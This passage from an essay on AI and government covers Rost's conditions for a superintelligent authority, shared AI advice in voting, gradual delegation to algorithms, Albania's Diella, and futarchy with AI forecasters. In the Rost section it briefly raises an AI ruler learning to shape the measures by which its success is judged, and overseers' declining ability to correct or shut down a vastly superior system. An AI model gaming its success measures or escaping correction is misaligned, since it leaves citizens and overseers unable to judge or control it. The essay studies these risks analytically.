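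The philosopher Daniel Innerarity goes further and denies that politics is a problem of calculation. He argues that fundamental public questions involve so much uncertainty that algorithms, however advanced, are by nature unsuited to settling them, and that democracy is an intelligent way of coping with that uncertainty. Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to prefer people, though, since they face it too. The argument is stronger when people disagree about the aims themselves, because there may be nothing to calculate until those affected have decided what they want. This is compatible with Estlund's view that some political questions have correct answers. An AI system could outperform everyone on those questions and still have no special claim to decide the others.

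John Danaher objected in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions lose legitimacy when they come from algorithms whose workings people cannot follow and in which they can hardly take part. He modelled this objection on Estlund's argument against epistocracy. He was pessimistic about both resisting such systems and adapting people to them.

Rost endorses a reply from later philosophical work that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only if it prevents citizens from judging whether the decision is acceptable. He separates opacity, which better tools or disclosure could fix, from incomprehensibility, which would remain even with full access to the system's reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations. COMPAS was a simple statistical model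 that its developer kept secret for commercial reasons, so publishing it would have removed most of the opacity. Publishing a system would not help if citizens could not follow its reasoning at all. Danaher's objection is therefore strongest against the systems whose superior abilities make AI rule attractive.

### Six conditions for a superintelligent authority

Rost tests the attractive case by imagining an AI system far more capable than any human institution, to which people give authority over a limited area such as monitoring compliance with treaties. Humans may suspend or dissolve its role and must periodically renew it. He assumes the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the results do not depend on its being hostile. He applies six conditions and finds structural failures in four.

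| Condition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and existing theory offers no remedy |
| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest its power | Fails, and existing theory offers no remedy |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | The wider system can survive its failure | Fails, but better institutions might help |
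| Accountability | Overseers can demand explanations and impose sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. That similarity lets legislators oversee central banks. With help from staff economists, they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and influence who replaces them. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. With a vastly superior AI system, all of these checks would weaken at once, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves.

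One objection to Rost's conditions is that he takes them from democratic and republican theory, so an undemocratic authority may be bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the conditions, and that central banks do much better than secret sentencing software. This only partly answers the objection, because a test can distinguish between human institutions and still be unfair to machines. Someone who thinks only good results matter could also reject the test.

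Rost has a better answer for that critic. To know that results are good, citizens need measures of success that capture what they care about. Judging whether the measures do so may require abilities that only the machine has, and the machine could also learn to shape the measures. This argument is persuasive for slow or subtle harms and for judging what other policies would have achieved, but less so for disasters such as famine, which people can notice without superior intelligence.

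### What a crowd can judge, and what shared advice does to it

Ordinary people may also judge better together than any of them does alone. The Condorcet jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, states the conditions. The voters face two options, one of which is correct, and each has the same chance *p* of choosing it, independently of the rest. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

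the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. If *p* is above one half, this chance approaches certainty as the group grows. Mulligan gives a comparison that suits AI rule well: voters who are each right 52% of the time do better than a despot who is right 98% of the time once there are more than 2,633 of them.

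Now suppose that every voter instead follows the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time.

| Voters | Majority right if each judges independently (52%) | Majority right if all follow one AI model (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 80% |
| 101 | 66% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 80% |
| 10,001 | 99.997% | 80% |

If voters all come to repeat a single judgement, a large electorate can do worse than it did before, even though each voter's judgement has improved greatly. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out, but a shared mistake affects every vote at once, so adding voters does not help.

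Even partial reliance can cause this. If only 100 of the 1,001 voters follow the model and the rest judge independently, the majority is right 2% of the time when the model is wrong. In a very large electorate, a bloc of about 4% following a wrong model is enough to produce the wrong result, because the other 96% favour the correct option by only 52 to 48. Using a variety of models would reduce the damage. If the voters divided equally among five models, each right 80% of the time and with unrelated errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Models trained on similar data may well share errors, so the benefit could be smaller.

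These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Real voters already share errors through parties and newspapers, as Mulligan points out, and the average voter may be right less than half the time on some questions. In that case, a larger electorate is less likely to reach the correct answer. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 48% of the time, the majority is right only about 10% of the time, and following a model that is right 80% of the time would be much better. An assistant that supplied facts but left the judgement to voters could also help them without leading them all to make the same errors.

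### Removing a ruler that people think is competent

A government that most people considered competent would probably be harder to remove. It would avoid some of the downturns and shortages that have helped bring down autocracies, and fewer officials would have a reason to defect. Citizens who wanted democracy back would also face the uncertainty that Gibbons describes, because they would have to argue for replacing a government that appeared to work with an untested alternative. Each success would be a reason to hand the AI system more decisions, and fewer people would keep the experience needed to make them.

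Support that depends on results can also vanish when the results are bad. Rost notes that the European Union relies heavily on its performance for legitimacy, which leaves it vulnerable when people dispute that performance. Voters in a democracy can dismiss a failed government and keep the system, because their loyalty to elections does not depend on one government's record. A regime that claimed to rule only because it was right would lose its justification if it lost its reputation for being right. Its operators might save it by installing a new model, as a king might dismiss an unpopular minister.

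How long the regime lasts would then depend partly on whether citizens could detect a decline in the ruler's accuracy. Suppose an AI ruler was right 98% of the time when it took power, and its accuracy later falls to 90%, making mistakes five times as common. Citizens can clearly judge the outcome of two major decisions a year, and they agree to replace the system if it gets at least two out of 20 wrong. After ten years at the lower accuracy, they would have a 61% chance of catching the decline. They would have a 6% chance of dismissing a system that had not declined over the same period. This assumes that they can recognise a wrong decision and that the ruler does not influence their verdict.

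Another copy of the same model would be almost worthless as a check, because it would tend to approve the mistakes it shared. A separately developed AI system would be better, as long as it made different errors. The government could also be required to publish measurable predictions before each decision, for an outside body to score, or to leave some regions under human government for comparison. These checks could remove a failing AI ruler only if the people running them had the power to suspend it and enough humans still knew how to govern in its place.

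## Could government pass to experts and algorithms by gradual delegation?

A democracy could become a technocracy without anyone seizing power or voting for the change. Officials could hand over tasks one at a time to AI systems and the specialists who run them, for sensible reasons such as lower costs or fewer mistakes. Elections would continue. Because the main indices of democracy are based largely on elections, the country might still be rated a democracy after its voters had lost most of their influence over what the government did.

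### From advice to approval

Gradual delegation could begin, for example, in an office that decides claims for disability benefits. An AI system first summarises each claim and recommends a decision to a caseworker. The caseworkers find that its recommendations are nearly always sound and check them less and less. Managers then let the system settle simple claims alone, and later most of the difficult ones. By this time the system's operators understand the claims better than anyone in the ministry, so the minister has the system draft the next set of eligibility rules. Parliament passes the rules, although its members cannot work out their effects without consulting a similar system.

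The law may name the same decision-makers throughout the delegation. A caseworker still signs the letters, the minister issues the rules and parliament votes on them. But with each step of delegation, it becomes less realistic for any of them to depart from what the experts or algorithms recommend.

Most governments seem to be near the beginning of this path. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examined a 2023 inventory of more than 1,000 uses of AI in the United States federal government. Most of them generated data, simplified it or supported human decisions, and none were AI agents that completed varied and complex tasks alone. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported that AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that their uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. These counts do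 not show how much officials rely on the tools.

There are also early examples of the later steps. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and its sponsor told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only afterwards. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had built an AI tool to help scrap half of about 200,000 federal rules. Officials had much less chance of catching the AI's mistakes than the councillors did, because the ordinance was short and easy to understand, while nobody could read 200,000 rules in the time available.

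### Single decisions, agencies and elections

Bullock and his co-authors take their framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are roughly equal in power. On one side of the corridor is a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society. On the other is an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

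AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that could analyse every camera feed in real time might enforce every minor law, including laws that people accept only because the police usually ignore small breaches. Companies and individuals could also use AI agents to arrange their affairs in ways too complex for the state to follow. This second danger is a reason to delegate, because a tax office that refused to use AI might be unable to examine returns that AI had prepared.

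Bullock and colleagues then consider how AGI would affect individual decisions, agencies and the ways voters influence them. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

For individual decisions, public administration scholars advise letting AI act alone only where a task is clear, repetitive and fairly simple. AGI would remove the reason for that limit. If it did better than officials on cost, scale and quality, good government would practically require automation. Automation might also be fairer. The US tax authority automatically opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for a basic program to process. More capable software could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But automation would weaken accountability, because nobody can punish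 an AI system as they would an official. A model shared by many agencies could also repeat one harmful mistake in all of them.

The change in agencies would be greater. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal bureaucracy divides work among trained officials with defined jobs and a clear chain of command. AI agents could fill those jobs one by one and leave the structure intact. Alternatively, an agency could become a single AI system that copied itself as needed, with few or no officials handling individual cases. Bullock and colleagues consider the centralisation of control perhaps the most important danger here. Unless designers built in ways for other people to influence the system, very few people would direct everything the agency did.

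Voters could also exercise their influence through AI. Researchers have tested whether language models can predict people's policy preferences, as a first step towards a "digital twin" that votes on its owner's behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that using a twin would seem reasonable if it represented its owner accurately in 99% of cases. But even that might not be accurate enough in a close vote. If 1% of all votes were miscast, and all of those should have gone to the majority side, its share would fall from 50.9% to 49.9%.

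An AI system might also write and rank the proposals the twins voted on, leaving elected representatives to supervise the system instead of speaking for their constituents. The government would then use the same kind of software to find out what the public wanted and to draft and carry out its policies. If the software got the public's wishes wrong, voters would have to rely on it to report their complaint.

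These arguments concern what AGI would make possible, not how likely that is. Bullock and colleagues also mention a reason to expect slower change. One tax department received a model that identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's results.

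### How far officials defer

Evidence on whether officials defer to algorithms is mixed, but in two European cases they rarely changed a program's output. Polish job centres began using a program in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Spanish police accepted the output of VioGén, a program that estimates the risk of further domestic violence, about 95% of the time.

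Officials who usually agree with an algorithm may not be deferring to it, because they might have reached the same decisions on their own. Deference is easier to detect when the algorithm is wrong. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had been shown some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. They could also see information about the family that did not come from the score.

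In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that people were more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. However, people may defer too much to both algorithms and experts. The participants also had no backlog of real cases and no manager asking why they had overruled the software.

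Together, these studies suggest that officials can resist bad advice when they have other information and time to use it. Gradual delegation would reduce both. As an agency cut staff and let the system collect evidence as well as assess it, the remaining officials would have less information to check its advice against.

European law can already treat an algorithm's output as a decision, even when a human gives the final approval. The EU restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 its Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid the restriction by having an employee routinely approve the algorithm's results.

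### What citizens accept

König, citing 2021 work by the political scientist Eri Bertsou, reports that citizens tend to want experts to design and carry out policies but not to make the final decision. Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella had earlier found more enthusiasm. In 19 of 27 EU countries, more than half the people surveyed in 2008 had a positive view of decision making by experts, though the share ranged from 20% to 90% across countries. Support for expert government apparently depends on which part of governing people have in mind.

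Support for AI decision-makers also depends on the question asked. When IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in several European countries, a quarter preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions (Bischof, 2019). In 2021 the university asked about giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm, and 51% of the Europeans surveyed were in favour. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and some respondents may have been expressing dislike of politicians more than trust in machines.

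More recent evidence is less favourable. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people remained sceptical of government AI. The organisation's 2025 survey asked respondents how likely public agencies were to meet six expectations when using AI, such as protecting personal data and leaving final decisions in critical areas to humans. In a survey experiment, telling participants about AI's efficiency increased their trust in government but reduced their sense of control. Emphasising the risks of delegation sharply reduced both.

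Public scepticism would probably defeat a referendum on replacing parliament with an AI system, but it is a weaker barrier to gradual delegation, which involves no such vote. People who want experts to design and implement policies but not to decide on them might accept every step except the last, and by then the final decision on policy would be a formality.

### Albania's AI "minister"

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025), and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". It had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online services.

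Diella had no legal powers of its own. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explained that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella as a member but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The Albanian Government's published cabinet list also put that responsibility beside his name. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions.

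A year later, in September 2026, the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the Diella project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition had asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for any decisions Diella took. The actress whose face and voice the avatar uses had sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed to appear only as a virtual assistant. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported that a court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the actress's case proceed.

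Prosecutors accused managers at the state agency that built and runs Diella of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group. The agency's director was under house arrest, and the authorities had frozen more than €40 million in assets. According to ABC Color, there was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. Even so, the case undermines the claim that software can take corruption out of procurement, because even a program that cannot be bribed depends on the people who configure it.

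Rama has since retreated from the original promise. When he presented a new procurement system, he said AI would support every stage but people would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from Albania's Media and Information Agency. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said anyone with concerns could check the process manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*.

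Diella's title transferred no power to a machine, and the decree left control with the prime minister. The less publicised plan could matter more, because under the new system Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. Specifications can decide a tender before anyone bids, for example by requiring a feature that only one company offers. The official who signed the contract would then have little left to decide, so a great deal depends on whether the manual checks are real.

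### Why delegation is hard to undo

The most predictable obstacle to taking decisions back is the loss of people who know how to make them. Suppose an agency stops hiring caseworkers once its AI system works well, and 10% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. After ten years, about 35% of the original caseworkers are left, even though the agency never had to dismiss anyone and no single year's loss looked dramatic.

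Now suppose a new government wants people to make the decisions again. Existing caseworkers have to train the recruits, so each year the agency can hire only 25% of its current staff number. Since 10% of staff still leave each year, the workforce grows by 15% a year.

| Length of hiring freeze | Caseworkers left | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | About 4 years |
| 10 years | 35% | About 7½ years |
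| 20 years | 12% | About 15 years |

In this example, every four years of the freeze add about three years of rebuilding. After a ten-year freeze, rebuilding would outlast most parliamentary terms, so a government that began it might lose office before voters saw any benefit. Rebuilding could be harder in practice, because the remaining staff might not have decided a case unaided for years, or easier if the agency rehired former staff or used AI to train new ones.

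Dependence on suppliers can keep a system in place even after a court has found it faulty. Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using figures from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025 because it had not managed to replace it. AI suppliers are making their models cheap to adopt. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US government agencies a year's access to their models for $1. The price may rise once an agency has rebuilt its work around one supplier's models.

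Speed and opacity make the problem worse. If an automated system decides thousands of claims a day, it can affect many people before anyone resolves the first appeal. If its rules also change continually, a version may be out of use by the time reviewers finish assessing it. Opacity makes it harder to show that a replacement would do better, and without such evidence ministers have little reason to risk the disruption of switching.

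Competition between states may also discourage them from reversing delegation. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to empower both democratic and authoritarian governments, and think democracies need to stay ahead. The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws, expecting this to make lawmaking 70% faster. A country that restored slower human decisions in cyber defence might put itself at risk. This argument is much weaker for disability benefits, where a rival state gains little if claims take an extra week. Competition could therefore entrench delegation in defence but leave states free to reverse it in most of domestic government.

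### When courts and voters took decisions back

Governments have ended automated schemes, sometimes after years of use. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand money back unless the person could prove they had not earned that income while on benefits.

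Robodebt unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid, and it later agreed to refund the money. Voters replaced that government in 2022, and the new one set up a royal commission, which in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". Courts, journalists, campaigners and an election helped expose or end the scheme and hold people responsible, as they are supposed to when a democratic government makes a mistake.

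The same case shows how slow correction can be. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher tribunal made the point publicly, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Robodebt was also unusually easy to expose, because it relied on simple arithmetic and victims could disprove the debts with their payslips. A highly capable system would probably make fewer mistakes, but people might find them much harder to recognise.

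Other reversals were faster. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm in England gave nearly 40% of A-level results a lower grade than teachers had recommended. Students protested, and ministers abandoned the algorithm's grades within four days. They could act so quickly because they already had the teachers' grades to use instead. In the same year a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system, ruling that it violated the right to private life. Poland scrapped its categories for the unemployed in 2019 after a ruling by its Constitutional Tribunal, even though clerks had hardly ever questioned them. Outsiders can therefore end a scheme even when the officials who run it defer to it.

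Voters are a less reliable check than courts. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election two months later and he stayed in office. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and most of them had not been falsely accused themselves.

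A defender could argue that such delegation is ordinary democratic government. Members of parliament have never checked every drug licence or benefit claim themselves. On this view, an AI system that decides millions of cases is no more undemocratic than a central bank or a department of civil servants, as long as parliament can withdraw the system's authority by an ordinary vote.

That is a good answer to the claim that delegation is undemocratic in itself, and it fits most current uses of AI. It is less convincing once withdrawal has become impractical. In the hiring freeze example, parliament could still abolish automated decisions after ten years by an ordinary vote, but the agency would have only 35% of the caseworkers it once needed. Revoking the delegation would have become harder every year, without any vote to make it so.

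Gradual delegation would not necessarily put experts in charge, either. Australian ministers wanted Robodebt for its expected savings, and they defended it when specialists in welfare law objected. Civil servants can warn ministers, delay them or leak to the press. An automated agency that carried out instructions immediately might give an elected government more power than it has now, strengthening the executive before the country came close to technocracy.

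## Could government by prediction markets take hold, and would it last?

Better AI forecasting would help futarchy more directly than any other form of government, because futarchy uses forecasts to decide policy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) argues that democracies often adopt bad policies because they fail to use information that somebody already has. He thinks speculative markets are better at collecting it. Betting markets predicted the results of US presidential elections more accurately than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. He therefore proposes that elected representatives define national welfare and that traders judge which policies would increase it.

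Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* objects to the simpler option of putting experts in charge, arguing that they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who knew most. In a market, anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price.

### One decision, with prices

Suppose parliament adopts a welfare index that combines income, health and leisure, and the index now stands at 100. Someone proposes a new railway. Two markets open, and both trade a contract that pays $1 for each point on the index five years from now. Trades in the first market count only if the government builds the railway, and trades in the second only if it does not.

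If the contract trades at $103 in the first market and $101 in the second, traders expect the index to be two points higher with the railway, so the proposal becomes law. The exchange cancels every trade in the second market and returns the money. A trader who paid $103 in the first market gains $3 if the index reaches 106 and loses $5 if it falls to 98.

Suppose an engineer knows the tunnels will flood and expects an index of 99 if the railway goes ahead. She can sell the contract at $103 and expect to make $4. But if her sales push the price below $101, the government rejects the railway and the exchange cancels her trades, so she earns nothing for preventing a mistake. Hanson recognises a similar problem for people who support unlikely proposals. He replies that other traders might still move the price before the deadline, and that the same knowledge can help people bet on other policies.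 He concedes that trading costs might make this incentive too weak.

In one version of Hanson's rules, a price difference would change the law only if it was at least twice the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Anyone could propose a policy for a fee of $100,000, and the government would pay back ten times that amount if the policy passed. Another market could veto the policy if its prices indicated that the policy would reduce welfare as representatives would define it a year later. This would guard against flaws in the current definition. Courts could still reject policies that violated constitutional rights.

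### Cheap forecasters for empty markets

Most political markets have too little trading for this. *Building the truth machine* (Hall and Elliot, 2026) reports that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices typically exceeds 20% of the midpoint in political contracts, compared with a few percentage points at most in a healthy market. With a gap that large, the railway would need a price difference of about $40 to pass Hanson's test. Hardly any proposal could meet that standard, so thinly traded markets would mostly preserve existing policy.

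Hanson argues that a market with power over important policies would not stay thinly traded, because people with a stake in the result would trade in it and others would join to profit from their mistakes. This is plausible for a major tax reform but less so for 1,000 minor regulations, which would need 2,000 markets.

AI forecasters could supply forecasts for those markets cheaply. Most are language models with extra software that guides them through the research. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch, a startup, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, one forecast for each of the 2,000 markets would cost more than $20 million from superforecasters and $10,000 from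 an AI system that charged $5 per forecast.

AI forecasting systems have quickly become more accurate. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that humans still outperformed AI models and projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its ForecastBench test. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

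These results do not show that AI is better than the best humans. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity on ForecastBench means the scores were statistically indistinguishable. Its author works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, but still compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. The cup's human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and its questions covered only about four months. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the Kalshi prediction market in seven months, but trading profits are also hard to interpret because traders who lose money seldom make the news.

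Futarchy also needs a harder kind of forecast, about what will happen if a government adopts a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Nobody has yet rigorously tested AI's conditional forecasts over the years or decades that many policies take to have their full effect.

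If AI forecasters became good enough, officials might not need markets. They could ask a model what a policy would cause, even if it is never adopted, whereas a market can only settle bets on observed events. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can answer such questions, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. But a government that relied on one model would lose futarchy's main safeguard, which is that anyone who thinks a forecast is wrong can profit by correcting it. A market would also lose much of that safeguard if most traders used the same model and shared its mistakes.

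### When prices measure correlation

Even excellent forecasters could produce misleading prices. A conditional price estimates how well off the country will be if it adopts a policy, not how much the policy helps. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares confusing the two to mistaking correlation for causation. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, from 2015, gives an example in which a nuclear attack on the United States and the election of Hillary Clinton both depend on whether Kim Jong-un is still in power. Bets would link her election to an attack even if electing her did not make one more likely.

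Suppose a policy has no effect on welfare, which is 110 in a boom and 90 in a slump. Booms and slumps are equally likely. The government adopts the policy 80% of the time in booms, when it has money to spare, and 20% of the time in slumps.

| Decision | Chance of a boom, given the decision | Chance of a slump, given the decision | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 = 106 |
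| Reject | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 90 = 94 |

The useless policy appears to add 12 points. Even a policy that reduced welfare by five points would look better than rejecting it, by 101 to 94.

The example assumes that the decision reflects information about the economy that traders lacked when they set the prices. If they already knew that a boom had begun, both contracts would trade at 110 and the policy would show no benefit.

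Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an experiment in which Bolton Bailey tested the problem with real traders and two coins. Coin A landed heads 60% of the time. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. Bailey would reveal which kind coin B was a day before the markets closed, then flip the coin with the higher price. Traders knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, but they bid coin B's price far above coin A's. This made sense because if coin B turned out to be the tails coin, Bailey would flip coin A and refund the bets on coin B.

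Hanson agrees that the early prices were biased. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set prices but before somebody makes the decision. His main remedy is to count prices only over a short, announced period, and either to let market prices determine the decision or to let officials with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision should be made, a new market could open before each possible date, with waiting as one option. In his Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the policies the system would otherwise accept.

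Random rejection would barely help in the boom-and-slump example if all rejections counted, since it would raise the price of the rejection contract only from 94 to about 94.6. It would work much better if bets on rejection paid out only when the rejection was random. Those rejections would come from the same mix of booms and slumps as the adoptions, so both contracts would trade at 106, correctly showing no benefit from adoption. But only one proposal in 40 would be randomly rejected, so traders would have little reason to study the effects of rejection.

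Bets that rarely pay out may also be easy to exploit. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical system that settles 1% of its markets, by coin flip. In the other 99%, officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor that kept its own price high would win the work through the officials in about 79% of cases and risk its money in only 0.5%. It could lose roughly 160 times the contract's value in those rare cases and still expect to break even.

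The same essay denies that putting the market in charge removes the bias. Suppose someone proposes a bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce welfare. If traders believe the market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts that count only if the bull is approved. The higher price could then get it approved. By the same logic, a market might reject a useful bailout because approving one would suggest that a crisis was coming.

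This effect depends on traders learning something new from the market's decision, and by the essay's own account it is weaker when they are all well informed. Its practical evidence comes from an internal market at Ford, where traders were too optimistic about some car features, but Ford may have cancelled bets on features it never showed to customers. Hanson's remedies look reasonable for a routine decision with a fixed date and public facts, but weaker in a war or banking crisis, when information arrives hourly and governments keep some of it secret.

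### Buying a policy or changing the measure

A construction company that wanted the railway built could try to get it approved by bidding up the price of the first contract. Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argue that the company would mostly just lose money to other traders. If the contract is worth $100 and the company pushes the price to $110, anyone who recognises the manipulation can sell and expect to make $10. In their theory, the chance of such profits attracts informed traders, so manipulation doesn't make prices less accurate on average and sometimes makes them more accurate. Laboratory experiments have supported the theory.

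The argument requires traders who have enough money to oppose the company and some idea of which way it wants to push the price. Hall and Elliot warn that in a market with almost no traders, one motivated person can move the price unopposed. AI forecasters that checked every market would make this harder. But like the engineer, they would earn nothing from correcting the price if the correction defeated the proposal.

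Wealth could also give some people more influence without manipulation. Hanson replies that rich people who bet without knowledge will lose their money, and that the government could limit how much each person may bet. AI weakens the first reply because rich people can now buy the knowledge. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a cofounder of Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers and expects AI systems to dominate popular prediction markets soon. Liang's winning bot was cheap, which is some evidence that the rich will not keep this advantage. If they did keep it, the policies might still be good, but few citizens could afford to contest them.

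Control of the welfare measure would be a more direct source of power. Traders bet on the official figure, so they would approve a harmful policy if they expected the statistics office to report that it had worked. Hanson would take the median of welfare measurements from several agencies. He would also bar markets from approving policies that substantially changed how welfare was measured. Those rules would guard against one corrupt agency, but not against a government that appointed loyal directors to all of them.

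Bettors have already tried to change the reporting that settles their bets. In March 2026, users of the prediction market Polymarket pressed Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, to change his account of an Iranian missile attack, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*. One of them, who had bet $900,000, threatened his life. The article also describes apparent insiders who made large profits by betting on American military action. Hanson wants insiders to trade because their trades make prices more informative, but letting them trade could also give officials a financial interest in starting a war.

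An honestly measured index could still be unjust. Hanson considers adding up the welfare of groups defined by region, ethnicity, age or income, and notes that different weights could produce affirmative action or discrimination. A governing party could give almost no weight to regions that voted against it. Traders would then favour policies that neglected those regions, even if no one manipulated prices or falsified statistics.

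### Trials with real decisions

Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026) that he had struggled to find organisations willing to try decision markets and that trials had begun only in the last few years. The main trials have been in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups, mostly in cryptocurrency, that manage shared funds through rules written in software. In October 2026 Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* put the total governed by decision markets at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each.

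One of the best known, MetaDAO, ran a market in March 2026 that closed another project's treasury. Holders of Ranger Finance's token accused the project of misrepresenting its 2025 revenue to attract investment and proposed returning the remaining money. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million left the treasury and trading pools, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets*. Supporters said the market had protected investors from a team that failed to deliver. Critics said it had let poorly informed traders force an inefficient result.

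MetaDAO makes all its decisions through futarchy, but Blockworks notes that any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel a proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 forum post, argues that DAOs need human reviewers like these because otherwise someone could design a proposal that raised the price of approval without creating matching value for token holders.

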